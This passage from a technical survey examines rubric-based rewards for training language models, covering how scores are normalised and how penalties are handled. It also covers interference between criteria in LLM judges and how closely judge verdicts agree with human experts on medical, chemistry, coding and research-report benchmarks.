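The scale of the scores also matters when they are compared against a fixed threshold. In *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) train with GRPO on HealthBench's scoring rule, and the divisor cancels out. But they also let the policy see the rubric while writing some responses, and train it to absorb the improvement only if the best of these responses beats its best unaided response by a set margin. The divisor affects whether a response clears that margin.

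The rules also differ again when developers add an outcome reward. Suppose a correct final answer adds 1, a wrong one subtracts 1, and a group contains the three solutions below. Each cell shows the total reward, followed by the GRPO advantage.

| Solution | With raw sum | With HealthBench's rule | With RLCER's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, S = 9 | 10 (+1.14) | 2 (+1.01) | 2 (+0.89) |
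| Correct answer, S = 4 | 5 (−1.30) | 1.44 (+0.35) | 1.67 (+0.51) |
| Wrong answer, S = 9 | 8 (+0.16) | 0 (−1.36) | 0 (−1.40) |

With raw sums, training would discourage a correct solution and slightly encourage a wrong one, because the rubric's 15-point range outweighs the outcome reward. Both scaled rules avoid this in the example here. HealthBench's rule can still score a wrong solution above a correct one when a rubric has more penalty points than merit points. With 4 merit points and 10 penalty points, a correct solution with every flaw and no merits gets 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, while a wrong solution with a perfect rubric score gets 0. RLCER's scaling prevents this, which is a good reason to prefer it in a combined reward.

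Clipping negative scores to 0 would also prevent it, but the policy would no longer learn which of two solutions with negative scores is worse. For example, three solutions with raw sums of 4, −1 and −6 normally get advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. If a program divides the sums by 9 and replaces negative scores with 0, the rewards are 0.44, 0 and 0, and the advantages become +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71. Inspect Evals clips only the average over the whole test, so clipping does not affect its scores for individual responses.

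### Flaws that are only partly present

StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that writes research reports and a judge that scores them against a rubric. For each criterion, the judge chooses "fully satisfied", "partially satisfied" or "not satisfied", which at first counted as 1, 0.5 and 0. The team found that strong models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, on the middle category. They removed it by counting "partially satisfied" as 0 for criteria that describe a merit and as 1 for criteria that describe a flaw.

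Suppose a solution half satisfies a merit worth 3 points and half commits a flaw worth −4. Under the original scheme, it gets 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Under the new one, it gets no credit for the merit and the full penalty for the flaw, for a total of −4. The team reasons that the policy should get no reward for half-finished work and should be penalized for any deviation.

This is stricter than the more common instruction to count a criterion as met only if all its parts are, under which the same solution gets 0. Under that instruction, the wording of a criterion can change the ranking. A solution that checks half its edge cases ranks with those that check none if the criterion is "checks all edge cases", but may rank with those that check everything if it is "fails to check edge cases". StepFun's mapping puts the solution at the bottom with either wording, but it also scores a small lapse the same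 as a complete failure.

### Do judges make more mistakes on penalties?

The evidence on whether judges read negative points correctly is mostly indirect. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on medical questions, once with rubrics that only awarded points and once with rubrics that also deducted them. The model scored 66.2 on HealthBench when trained without penalties and 63.2 when trained with them, even though HealthBench itself deducts points for flaws.

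Li and colleagues blame the grader, which they say judges negative criteria inaccurately. They cite the HealthBench paper for this and did not measure their own grader's accuracy on such criteria. Their explanation is plausible, but adding penalties also changes what the reward covers and how much each merit counts. On a second medical test, LLMEval-Med, the merits-only model led 75.3 to 74.2. That gap is too small to rely on, especially since the paper elsewhere gives 79.5 for what appears to be the same merits-only model.

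A fair test would have one judge score the same solutions twice, once with criteria that subtract points for each flaw and once with criteria that award points for avoiding it. No such test seems to have been published.

### Negative points in RLCER's filter

Programs can also mishandle the sign of a criterion's points. RLCER's filter requires a correlation above 0.2 between a criterion's verdicts and correct final answers. This makes sense for criteria with positive points, but a useful penalty should be True more often when the final answer is wrong, so its correlation should be negative.

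The filter, as Sheng and colleagues write it, would discard sound penalties and keep ones that the judge misreads. Suppose four of the eight solutions to a problem are correct, and a flaw appears in three of the wrong ones and one of the correct ones. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and correctness is −0.5, so the filter drops the criterion even though it works well. If the judge misreads the criterion and inverts every verdict, the correlation becomes +0.5 and the filter keeps it. The program then deducts points from three correct solutions and only one wrong one.

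It would also discourage the policy from writing penalties, since the policy earns a reward for the share of its criteria that pass. The code may reverse the verdicts on penalties first, but the paper's equations do not. If the code does not either, penalties probably contribute little to RLCER's improvement over outcome-only training.

Two papers remedy this by having the judge answer whether the flaw is present and reversing the answer in the program. Zhang and colleagues replace v with 1 − v for negative criteria when they measure how often the policy succeeds, so that 1 always means success. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* codes an avoided pitfall as 1 for its calculations.

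### What penalties add

The best argument for penalties is that a list of merits can miss errors. A proof may define its variables, state the right theorem and reach the right answer, yet contain a false lemma that none of the merits covers. Without a penalty, the lemma does not lower the score. Mahmoud and colleagues used only criteria with positive points in their experiments, and factual correctness and conciseness declined as the policy satisfied more of the rubric. They did not train with penalties, so it is unclear how much penalties would have helped.

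Penalties also distinguish a misleading answer from an empty one. In *Beyond Fluency*, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) had human scorers mark four models on 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture. The researchers allowed scores below zero because they considered a wrong answer with added fabrications worse than an unhelpful one. Every model had at least one negative score. GPT-5.6 had the highest median, 61.5%, but also the lowest single score, −44.8%. Without penalties, that response could not have scored lower than a blank answer.

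However, their method would be hard to use in training. The scorers wrote the penalties after reading each response, so they judged different models against different lists of flaws. In training, someone would have to predict the flaws in advance or write a new list for each response.

Penalties also do not ensure that a fatal error leads to a low score. *MoReBench* (2025), which tests moral reasoning, assigns −1 to a minor problem such as an unhelpful tangent, −2 to a significant error such as faulty logic, and −3 to an error that can invalidate the reasoning completely. These distinctions are sensible, but a solution with three merits worth 3 each and one fatal error still gets 6 of a possible 9. In mathematics, a clear layout should not make up for an invalid proof. A rule that caps the score when a solution has a fatal flaw would work better than a larger penalty, although a single false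 positive would then severely lower the score of a sound solution.

### Rewriting flaws as merits

Developers who distrust a judge's handling of penalties can often reword them as positive criteria. Suppose they replace "fails to check edge cases" (−4) with "checks edge cases" (+4). A solution that checks edge cases now gets 4 points instead of 0, and one that doesn't gets 0 instead of −4. Every raw sum rises by 4, so group normalisation gives the same advantages as before. RLCER's score also stays the same, because the lowest and highest possible totals rise by 4 too. HealthBench's score changes from 4/9 to 8/13 in the running example, because the positive points now total 13, up from 9. If developers reword every penalty this way, HealthBench's rule and RLCER's become the same.

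The arithmetic therefore gives little reason to prefer either wording, so the better one is whichever the judge decides more accurately. Omissions are probably easier to judge when written as merits, because this removes a negative and lets the judge point to the check if there is one. For errors, a penalty is probably easier, because the judge can quote the line that divides by a quantity that might be zero. The merit version, "never divides by a quantity that might be zero", adds a negative and leaves nothing to quote. Until someone tests this directly, it is reasonable to write omissions as merits and keep penalties for errors that a judge can point to in the text.

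## Can one criterion be judged without the others influencing it?

When a judge sees the whole rubric, the other criteria usually have some influence on its verdict for each one. Showing it only one criterion at a time prevents this. In tests on medical conversations, even the better open models changed about one verdict in ten when given the full list instead of a single criterion. However, other experiments suggest that these changes don't make judges less accurate on average, which weakens the case for judging each criterion in a separate call.

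### The independence rule

Sheng and colleagues tell RLCER's judge to assess each criterion separately, meaning that a flaw or merit found under one criterion must not affect the verdict on another. The exception is when a criterion explicitly refers to another one, as "Corrects the error described in criterion 4" would.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* states the rule as an equation. Let c be the text under judgement, R a list that contains the criterion r, and M(c, R)[r] the judge's verdict on r. An independent judge satisfies

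M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

for any two lists R and R′ that contain r. The verdict must be the same whether r stands alone, comes first of five or comes last of fifteen. Interference is any departure from this.

The equation does not allow for RLCER's exception. A judge shown "corrects the error described in criterion 4" without the other criteria cannot decide whether it is met. The simplest solution is to avoid writing criteria that refer to others. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several cognitive abilities, requires each criterion's score to be independent of the others.

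### The halo effect

People also find the rule hard to follow. In *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), the psychologist Edward Thorndike examined how army officers rated their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character. The ratings were more closely correlated than he thought the qualities themselves could be, as though each officer had formed one general impression and applied it to every quality. Psychologists now call this the halo effect. Similarly, a model that has marked True for a mathematical solution's clear plan and clear layout may accept too readily that the solution also saves work.

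But good solutions tend to be good in several ways at once, so verdicts that rise and fall together do not prove a halo effect. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, distinguish real correlations between qualities (true halo) from the effect of a rater's general impression (halo error). They found no relationship between the two in ratings of job performance. *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) recommended that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes, partly because these measures mix true halo with halo error.

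This is easier to test with language models. A researcher can give a judge the same solution twice and change only the list of criteria, so any systematic change in a verdict must come from the list. This procedure misses one kind of halo effect, though. A polished solution could create a general impression that raises every verdict, even when the judge sees one criterion per call.

### One flaw, two penalties

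Even a judge that scores each criterion independently can penalize one mistake twice, because two criteria may describe the same flaw. In the example about the digits of 2013, one criterion takes off 4 points for failing to check edge cases, and another takes off 2 for listing small sets by hand. Suppose a solution lists one set by hand and leaves out a few years without correcting the omission. A judge could reasonably apply both penalties. If the solution also has all three merits, it scores (9 − 6 + 6) / 15 = 0.60 under RLCER's rule. With only the larger penalty, it would score 0.73.

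Mathematics examiners often avoid this by giving "follow-through" marks, which give students credit for later steps that follow correctly from an earlier wrong value. A judge that obeys the independence rule cannot make this adjustment on its own. If it withholds the second penalty because it has already applied the first, the score may be fairer, but its verdict on the second criterion then depends on its verdict on the first.

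Overlapping criteria are probably common in RLCER, because the eight rubrics for a problem are likely to repeat one another and all their criteria that pass the filter appear to go into one pool. If six of the rubrics contain the same 3-point merit and one contains a different 3-point merit, the repeated merit accounts for 18 of the 21 points. The filter doesn't remove the copies, because copies that get the same verdicts have the same correlation with correct answers.

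The remedy for overlapping criteria is to edit the rubric. *GIM* requires each criterion to test exactly one aspect of a response. This helps, but two criteria can still test the same aspect. A program could flag pairs of criteria whose verdicts match on nearly every solution. Some of those pairs will test separate merits that good solutions happen to share, so someone would still have to read each pair before deleting a criterion.

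### Four tests for interference

The interference study tested Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on three datasets. HealthBench supplied medical conversations with an average of 11.5 true-or-false criteria each, and the researchers used at most 10 per conversation. ResearchQA supplied scientific questions with about 7.5 criteria each, scored from 0 to 4. FLASK supplied general instructions with three fixed criteria, scored from 1 to 5.

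The researchers designed four tests. The right-hand column applies each to a criterion from the digits problem.

| Test | What changes | Example for "fails to check edge cases" |
|---|---|---|
| Adding criteria | one criterion becomes a list | alone, then with the other four |
| Nested lists | a short list becomes a longer one | in a list of two, then in a list of four that includes those two |
| Reordering | the order of the list | fourth, then first |
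| Unrelated criteria | the list gains criteria from other conversations | with "recommends seeing a doctor" added |

The paper gives no separate results for nested lists. The table below gives the results of the other three tests on HealthBench. The first figure is the share of criteria that kept the same verdict, and the figure in brackets is the share of conversations in which every criterion kept its verdict.

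| Judge | Alone or in the full list | Reordered | Unrelated criteria added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% (22%) | 88.6% (39%) | 87.6% (34%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% (34%) | 88.8% (34%) | 89.6% (46%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% (36%) | 90.0% (42%) | 89.2% (42%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% (8%) | 78.3% (18%) | 75.5% (20%) |

Chance does not explain these changes, because every judge agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when the researchers repeated the same call with a different random seed. The bracketed figures are imprecise, though. The researchers set aside a tenth of each dataset for testing, which is only 50 conversations for HealthBench. There, 36% means 18 conversations, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%.

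All three tests changed a similar share of Qwen3-32B's verdicts: 11.3% when going from one criterion to a full list, 10.0% when reordering the list, and 10.8% when adding criteria from other patients' conversations. It is odd that the last share is about as high as the others, since those criteria should be irrelevant to the conversation being judged. Many of the changed verdicts may be borderline ones that almost any change to the prompt would alter. The study lacks a control for this, such as rewording the instructions while still giving the judge only one criterion. It therefore shows that verdicts depend on the list, but not how much the content of the other criteria matters. Order clearly matters by itself, as Xu and colleagues (2026) also found.

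### Why most lists change

Of Qwen3-32B's verdicts, 88.7% stayed the same, but only 36% of its lists of verdicts did, because one changed verdict changes the whole list. If each verdict has a 0.887 chance of staying the same, independently of the others, a list for *n* criteria stays the same with probability 0.887ⁿ. That is 0.55 for five criteria, 0.30 for ten and 0.17 for fifteen, the most that RLCER's policy may write in a rubric. The observed 36% is slightly above the 0.30 for ten criteria because some conversations had fewer.

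The study also drew random lists of two, four and eight HealthBench criteria, which makes it possible to check the multiplication.

| Criteria in the list | Verdicts Qwen3-32B kept | Unchanged lists, by multiplication | Unchanged lists, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 61% | 60% |
| 8 | 88.4% | 37% | 35% |

The number of lists that stayed the same is very close to what the multiplication predicts. The changes are scattered, and most conversations get one or two. If the changes had clustered in a few difficult conversations, many more lists would have stayed the same.

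The share of unchanged lists is a strict measure, because one changed verdict makes the whole list count as changed. With ten criteria, 88.7% agreement means about one changed verdict per list. This moves the score by a tenth if the criteria have equal weight, but that can easily change which of two solutions ranks higher. A judge would have to keep about 99% of its verdicts to leave 90% of ten-criterion lists unchanged.

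### Longer lists and earlier analyses

Interference grows with the number of criteria in the list, but much more for graded marks than for true-or-false verdicts. On ResearchQA, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's marks and the marks it gave when judging each criterion alone was 0.20 points in lists of two and 0.36 in lists of eight. On HealthBench, it changed 10.5% of its verdicts in lists of two and 11.6% in lists of eight, so most of the effect came from adding a second criterion. Llama-3.1-8B's share of changed verdicts rose more, from 20.3% to 26.7%.

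To find the source of the influence, the researchers measured attention in Qwen3-14B, which is how much the model draws on each earlier passage as it writes each token. On ten ResearchQA answers, 62% of the attention from each criterion's analysis went to that same analysis. Another criterion's analysis received 3.9% on average, and another criterion's wording received 1.8%. The strongest link the researchers single out was from the second analysis to the first, at 17%.

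The judge's own earlier analyses are therefore a more likely source of interference than the wording of the other criteria. The evidence is weak, because it covers only ten answers and a model can attend to a passage without changing its verdict. If the inference is right, writing out reasons when judging criteria together may improve the verdict that follows them, but it also adds text that could influence later verdicts. In RLCER's bare list, the only earlier output that can influence a later verdict is the True and False values, unless the judge reasons privately first. Nobody seems to have tested whether a bare list reduces interference.

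### Separate calls, small batches and voting

Judging each criterion in a separate call satisfies the equation by design because the other criteria are not in the prompt. *AutoRubric*, an open-source grading framework by Delip Rao and Chris Callison-Burch (not the 2025 training method with the same name), uses separate calls by default to keep judges from conflating criteria. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of real user chats in Brazilian Portuguese, instead sends all the yes-or-no criteria in one call so that the judge reads the conversation only once.

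Small batches limit how many verdicts a judge can misplace, but the HealthBench results suggest that they barely improve consistency. Qwen3-32B changed nearly as many verdicts with lists of two criteria as with lists of eight. Batches may work better with stronger judges, since Claude Opus 4.6 changed few verdicts in Plesner and colleagues' batches of three.

Another remedy is to judge the list several times in different orders and take a majority vote on each criterion. Suppose a judge gives its usual verdict on a criterion in 90% of orders, and the orders act independently. Two or three of three votes will then give the usual verdict with probability

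0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.97.

The actual improvement is probably smaller. The verdict on a borderline criterion may flip in half of all orders, and a majority vote is then no more reliable than a single call. Voting also cannot remove an influence that is present in every order. If including "fails to check edge cases" makes a judge stricter about clarity, all three verdicts on clarity will be too strict. For a five-criterion rubric, three calls with the full list also save little compared with five short calls with one criterion each.

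None of these papers tests voting over different criterion orders. The nearest evidence is from *AutoRubric*, which repeated each single-criterion judgement three or five times on 80 chatbot conversations. Voting over the repeats raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points and lowered GPT-5.4-nano's by 2.0 to 4.1. *AutoRubric* ran each configuration only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but voting didn't reliably improve accuracy.

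### Training a judge to match its own isolated verdicts

The interference study's training method, SARA (Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment), brings a joint judge's analyses closer to its isolated ones. It requires no human labels or stronger model. Each training step works as follows.

1. The judge receives an answer and the whole list, in a new random order and sometimes with unrelated criteria added. It writes an analysis and a verdict for each criterion.
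2. A program separates the analyses from the verdicts and headings.
3. A second copy of the judge, the teacher, reads each analysis with only the matching criterion in its prompt. It writes nothing new. At each position, it gives the probability of every possible next token.
4. Training moves the judge's probabilities, computed with the whole list in view, toward the teacher's.
5. For the verdicts and headings, the teacher sees the whole list too. Training keeps the judge close to the teacher there, which protects the format.
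6. The teacher's weights then move a thousandth of the way toward the judge's, so the target changes slowly.

In the earlier fill-in-the-blank example, the mark for factual support fell from 3 to 2 when Qwen3-14B judged the full list of criteria. When it saw that criterion alone, it wrote in its analysis that the answer was accurate but lacked a citation. With the full list, it wrote that the answer did not provide any factual evidence. Suppose that, after "does not provide", the judge gives "any" a probability of 0.6 with the full list and 0.2 with the single criterion. Training lowers the 0.6 toward 0.2, which makes the harsher sentence less likely.

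The quantity that training minimizes is

L = L_distill + 0.4 × L_preserve,

where L_distill is the average gap between the judge's and the teacher's probabilities over the analyses, and L_preserve is the same kind of average over the verdicts and headings.

The table shows the share of verdicts or marks that stayed the same between single criteria and the full list, before and after training.

| Judge | HealthBench (true or false) | ResearchQA (0 to 4) |
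|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% → 87.4% | 77.4% → 91.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% → 90.3% | 76.8% → 90.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% → 88.1% | 72.0% → 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% → 83.0% | 71.1% → 85.3% |

The gains on graded marks are large and carry over to other material. After training only on ResearchQA, Qwen3-14B improved from 72.2% to 82.0% on FLASK. But the strongest model, Qwen3-32B, did not improve on true-or-false verdicts, which matter more for a judge like RLCER's. The researchers point out that it was already fairly consistent and that a True or False provides less training signal than a graded mark.

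The trained judges also write more. Qwen3-8B went from 405 to 611 tokens per HealthBench conversation, which offsets some of the saving from joint judging. SARA works much less well when a model reasons privately before it answers. Private reasoning has no fixed headings, and one paragraph may discuss several criteria, so the program often matches text to the wrong one. In this mode, Qwen3-14B kept every mark on only 29% of ResearchQA answers, compared with 52% in the ordinary mode. This is a serious limitation because many newer judges reason privately.

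A simpler method produced nearly the same consistency. The researchers had Qwen3-14B judge each ResearchQA criterion alone, joined the results into full lists and fine-tuned the model to reproduce them. It then kept 90.9% of its marks, slightly more than with SARA. When judging criteria alone, it matched 89.2% of the original model's marks, compared with 92.5% with SARA. This larger change is a drawback only if the original marks were good.

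The simpler method would suit RLCER well, because its small judge already learns by imitating a larger model. The larger model could judge each criterion separately, and the small one could learn to return all the verdicts in a single list. Preparing the training data would take more computation, but using the small judge afterwards would not.

### When the other criteria help

All of these remedies treat the isolated verdict as the right one, but the interference paper acknowledges that it may not be, because related criteria can give the judge useful context. In the digits problem, one criterion requires a count for every digit set. A judge that recounts the sets to judge this criterion may find that the solution left out the years starting with 3, which would help it decide whether the solution checks its edge cases. A judge that sees only the edge-case criterion might not recount the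 sets.

The paper's own comparison with GPT-4.1 gives some support to this objection. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of criteria when judging the full list and 72.9% when judging them one at a time. Llama-3.1-8B also did better with the full list (72.6% versus 70.2%), but the two larger Qwen models did slightly better with single criteria. After SARA, Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 on full lists fell to 73.1%, as expected if training had pulled good full-list verdicts toward worse single-criterion ones. But Llama's rose to 75.5%, which doesn't fit that explanation. GPT-4.1 also makes mistakes, so comparisons with human labels are more informative.

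*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared judging five criteria in one call with judging each in a separate call. Human annotators chose the better response, or a tie, on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality for 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Twelve language models then judged the pairs both ways. When the models gave reasons, separate calls lowered every model's macro F1, by 3.0 points on average. Without reasons, the average difference was 0.2 points. The reasons given in separate calls were twice as long but matched the human choices slightly less often.

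One possible explanation is that a judge asked only about truthfulness looks for a difference in truthfulness. Given all five criteria, it can record the difference under relevance and call truthfulness a tie. The annotators called truthfulness a tie for 72% of pairs. This effect would matter less for true-or-false verdicts on a single solution, where there is no second response to compare. Also, only one annotator judged each pair, and a second person reviewed the choice. The result is still a good reason not to assume that separate calls are more accurate.

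In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a test closer to rubric judging. Their own earlier framework had made a separate call for each criterion by default. Here they compared separate calls with full-list calls, using three newer judges on 5,003 human-labeled response-criterion pairs. Most of the criteria used graded scales. They also repeated some of the full-list calls unchanged to see how many verdicts would differ anyway.

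| Judge | Verdicts that differed between separate and full-list calls | Verdicts that changed on an identical full-list rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Interference therefore persists in newer models, although about half or more of the apparent effect is ordinary inconsistency. Some of the rest could come from changes to the models, since the two sets of runs were eight days apart. The data most similar to step-by-step solutions are university chemistry answers judged on true-or-false criteria. For these answers, the two procedures disagreed on 11.8%, 6.6% and 13.7% of verdicts, with the judges in the same order.

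Yet the full-list verdicts were as accurate as the separate ones. Across all the data, accuracy was 1.5 points higher with full lists for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.4 higher for Gemini and 0.3 higher for DeepSeek. Most of the advantage for Luna and Gemini came from a set of essays by language learners. Without those essays, all three differences were small enough to be due to chance. When true-or-false verdicts change but accuracy stays the same, about as many must go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. Full lists also cost between a fifth and almost half less.

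With separate calls, developers can reword or delete one criterion without changing the verdicts on the others, apart from the judge's ordinary inconsistency. Accuracy figures don't measure this advantage. In joint judging, editing one criterion can change any of the verdicts, so developers have to recheck the whole rubric to know what the edit did.

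## How often do the judge's verdicts match those of human experts?

Recent judges match human labels on about three in four verdicts on medical conversations or chemistry answers. In medicine, that is roughly how often two physicians agree. When the criteria are unusually clear, judges match human labels on about nine in ten verdicts. There is much less evidence on mathematical reasoning, because most comparisons with human graders concern the overall mark for a proof, and experts often disagree about whether a particular argument is flawed.

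### Medical conversations

In HealthBench, the best-known comparison, physicians decided whether chatbot replies met certain criteria, and GPT-4.1's verdicts reached a macro F1 of 0.709 against theirs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) counts 60,896 labels from 186 physicians in these data, covering 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. The physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of the pairs.

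Raw agreement is almost useless for evaluating a judge here, because a judge that always answered True would match 77.0% of the physicians' labels, and two physicians match each other only about 77.5% of the time. That judge's macro F1 would be 0.44. Agreement between physicians is modest after correcting for chance, with a kappa of about 0.36 if every combination had two graders, as most did.

The data cover only 34 of HealthBench's tens of thousands of criteria, all of them general ones that physicians validated. Rao and Callison-Burch note that HealthBench's developers refined their criteria for the grader. A criterion that a model writes for a single problem, as in RLCER, gets no such human checking.

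Agreement between judges and physicians differed in two later benchmarks. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, checked its graders on 52 of the original English cases. They reached a macro F1 of 0.667 to 0.674 against the physicians, who reached 0.728 against one another. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians, 135 people in total, each judged the same 82,500 items. Its own judge model scored between 0.81 and 0.84 against them. The two benchmarks use different criteria as well as different judges, so the higher scores don't show that the *ClinConsensus* judge is better.

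### Research reports, code and professional tasks

The most favorable results come from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026). Its test set, RuVerBench, has 1,615 verdicts on research reports and 843 on records of coding agents at work. Two groups of people labelled all the items independently and agreed on 90.4% of them, a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then settled the disagreements.

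Peng and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, which averages the share of True cases that a judge marks True and the share of False cases that it marks False. Guessing would score 50. On the reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7, the highest of 18 judges, and the human labellers averaged 94.5 against the final labels. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 scored highest with 89.4, and the humans averaged 90.5.

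Smaller judges did worse, especially on long material. Qwen3.5-9B scored 88.1 on the reports, which average 7,100 tokens, but 71.6 on the coding records, which average 49,400. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 51.6 on the reports and 61.7 on the coding records. Among the report criteria, those about logic are closest to the criteria for step-by-step reasoning, and most judges scored lower on them than on criteria about format. GPT-5.4 scored 95.1 on format and 86.4 on logic, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well on both.

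The coding results also limit the earlier finding that judges lose no accuracy when they judge a whole list of criteria at once. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria into one call, all six judges they tried lost accuracy on the coding records, often by ten points or more. The effect on the reports was small and mixed. The test used only about 170 coding cases, but a loss there makes sense because the judge must find separate evidence for each criterion in a very long text.

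*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges with experts on more than 3,400 verdicts from ProfBench, a set of professional tasks in fields such as finance and physics. With the researchers' own prompt, the judges reached kappas between 0.56 and 0.58 and F1 scores between 0.78 and 0.80. GPT-5 mini, a cheap model, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so choosing a larger judge didn't help, at least on these criteria.

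The weakest result comes from *RubricEval* (2026), which contains 3,486 verdicts on whether chatbots followed instructions. GPT-4o got only 55.97% right on the benchmark's hard subset. This result is also the least informative about current judges, because GPT-4o is an old model. Peng and colleagues also point out that people labelled only a limited part of the data. *RubricEval* finds that judging one criterion at a time works better than judging a checklist, which agrees with the coding result.

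### Two possible verdicts or three

Adding a middle verdict lowers judges' agreement with people, though by less than the F1 scores below suggest. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had nine annotators assess 303 research reports against human-written criteria. The annotators and three model judges chose between "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied". The judges' macro F1 against the annotators was between 0.53 and 0.57. It rose to between 0.72 and 0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

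Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to separate good reports from bad ones. However, some of the gain in agreement comes simply from having fewer categories. Merging two categories removes every disagreement over which of them applies, and random guessing scores about 0.33 with three equally common categories but 0.50 with two. Two categories still look better when measured from those baselines, with the judges getting about half of the way to perfect agreement, compared with about a third for three categories. The experiment doesn't show how well a judge would do if it had to choose between True and False from the start, since it would then have to classify each half-met criterion as one or the other.

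The wording of the criteria made as much difference. Adding a short example to each criterion raised the two-category scores by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered the scores to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. The human labels presumably refer to the original wording, so the expansion may have changed what some criteria meant. Even so, the result is a reason to be cautious about elaborate criteria like those in RLCER's example.

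| Study | Material | Human labels | Judges' result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 60,896 | macro F1 0.709 (GPT-4.1) | physicians disagree on 22.5% of items |
| *JHealthBench-L* | 52 HealthBench cases | 852 | macro F1 0.67 | 0.73 |
| *ClinConsensus* | Chinese medical answers | 82,500 per group | macro F1 0.81–0.84 | two groups of physicians |
| Peng and colleagues | research reports | 1,615 | balanced accuracy up to 94.7 | 94.5 |
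| Peng and colleagues | coding records | 843 | balanced accuracy up to 89.4 | 90.5 |
| Tkachenko and colleagues | professional tasks | over 3,400 | kappa 0.56–0.58 | non-experts, 0.28 on a subset |
| Sharma and colleagues | research reports | about 7,800 | macro F1 0.72–0.76 (two categories) | 12–17 points higher at best |
| *RubricEval* | chatbot instructions | 3,486 in all, not all human | 56% on the hard subset (GPT-4o) | – |

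### How good is the human baseline?

Several of these studies suggest that judges are nearly as good as people, but that depends on which people and on how the researchers scored them. In Tkachenko and colleagues' study, non-experts relabelled 367 criteria. Their kappa with the experts was 0.28, while GPT-5 mini's was 0.46 on the same criteria. The judge did better than the non-experts, but this doesn't show that it is as good as a second expert.

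Scoring people against labels that they helped to set makes them look better than they are. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians reached a macro F1 of 0.744 against each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 against the final labels. A judge that scored 0.80 against the final labels would therefore look better than a physician if compared with the first figure, but worse if compared with the other two. The human scores in RuVerBench are inflated in the same way, so its best judges may be better than a typical labeller.

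Removing difficult cases has a similar effect. Peng and colleagues dropped about 6% of their criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, and they excluded criteria that combined several conditions. Agreement is likely to be lower on unedited criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch describe an extreme case in their own sample of 406 HealthBench verdicts, where physicians appear to agree with one another 98.1% of the time. The sample leaves out ties, so whenever exactly two physicians gave a verdict, they agreed. On the 50 items with three or more physicians, the figure is 87.3%, and none of the judges was measurably better or worse.

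### Chemistry answers

Teaching assistants had marked the university chemistry answers from the test of separate and full-list calls against 27 true-or-false criteria. In these answers, students explained, for example, why removing successive electrons from silicon takes more and more energy. Rao and Callison-Burch tested judges on 819 of the teaching assistants' verdicts. The judges included two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

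| Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | Absent merits marked True | Present merits marked False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.8% | 0.54 | 30.1% | 16.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76.1% | 0.52 | 21.1% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 79.2% | 0.56 | 30.4% | 14.2% |
| Jev | 81.0% | 0.59 | 32.2% | 10.1% |
| Decider | 80.3% | 0.59 | 28.6% | 13.6% |

Each answer has about seven criteria, so at this accuracy the judge's verdicts differ from the teaching assistant's on one or two criteria per answer. The decision models did at least as well as the language models, so a judge evidently doesn't need to write out reasons to decide criteria like these. This may not hold for long solutions, since the chemistry answers average only about 120 words.

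A judge that is lenient on one kind of material may be strict on another. Luna gave chemistry students credit for 30.1% of the merits they lacked, but on HealthBench it missed 40.4% of the merits that were present. Peng and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 added its own requirements when judging coding records but accepted partial reasoning in research reports.

*AutoRubric* suggests how much the judges could improve. In a 2024 study by Sonkar and colleagues, GPT-4 matched 70.9% of the teaching assistants' verdicts on the same test answers. A much smaller model trained on the assistants' verdicts matched 86.8%, more than any of the newer judges. The smaller model probably did better because the assistants followed conventions that the criteria don't state, and a model can learn these from their marking. Showing Gemini 3 Flash five marked examples raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%.

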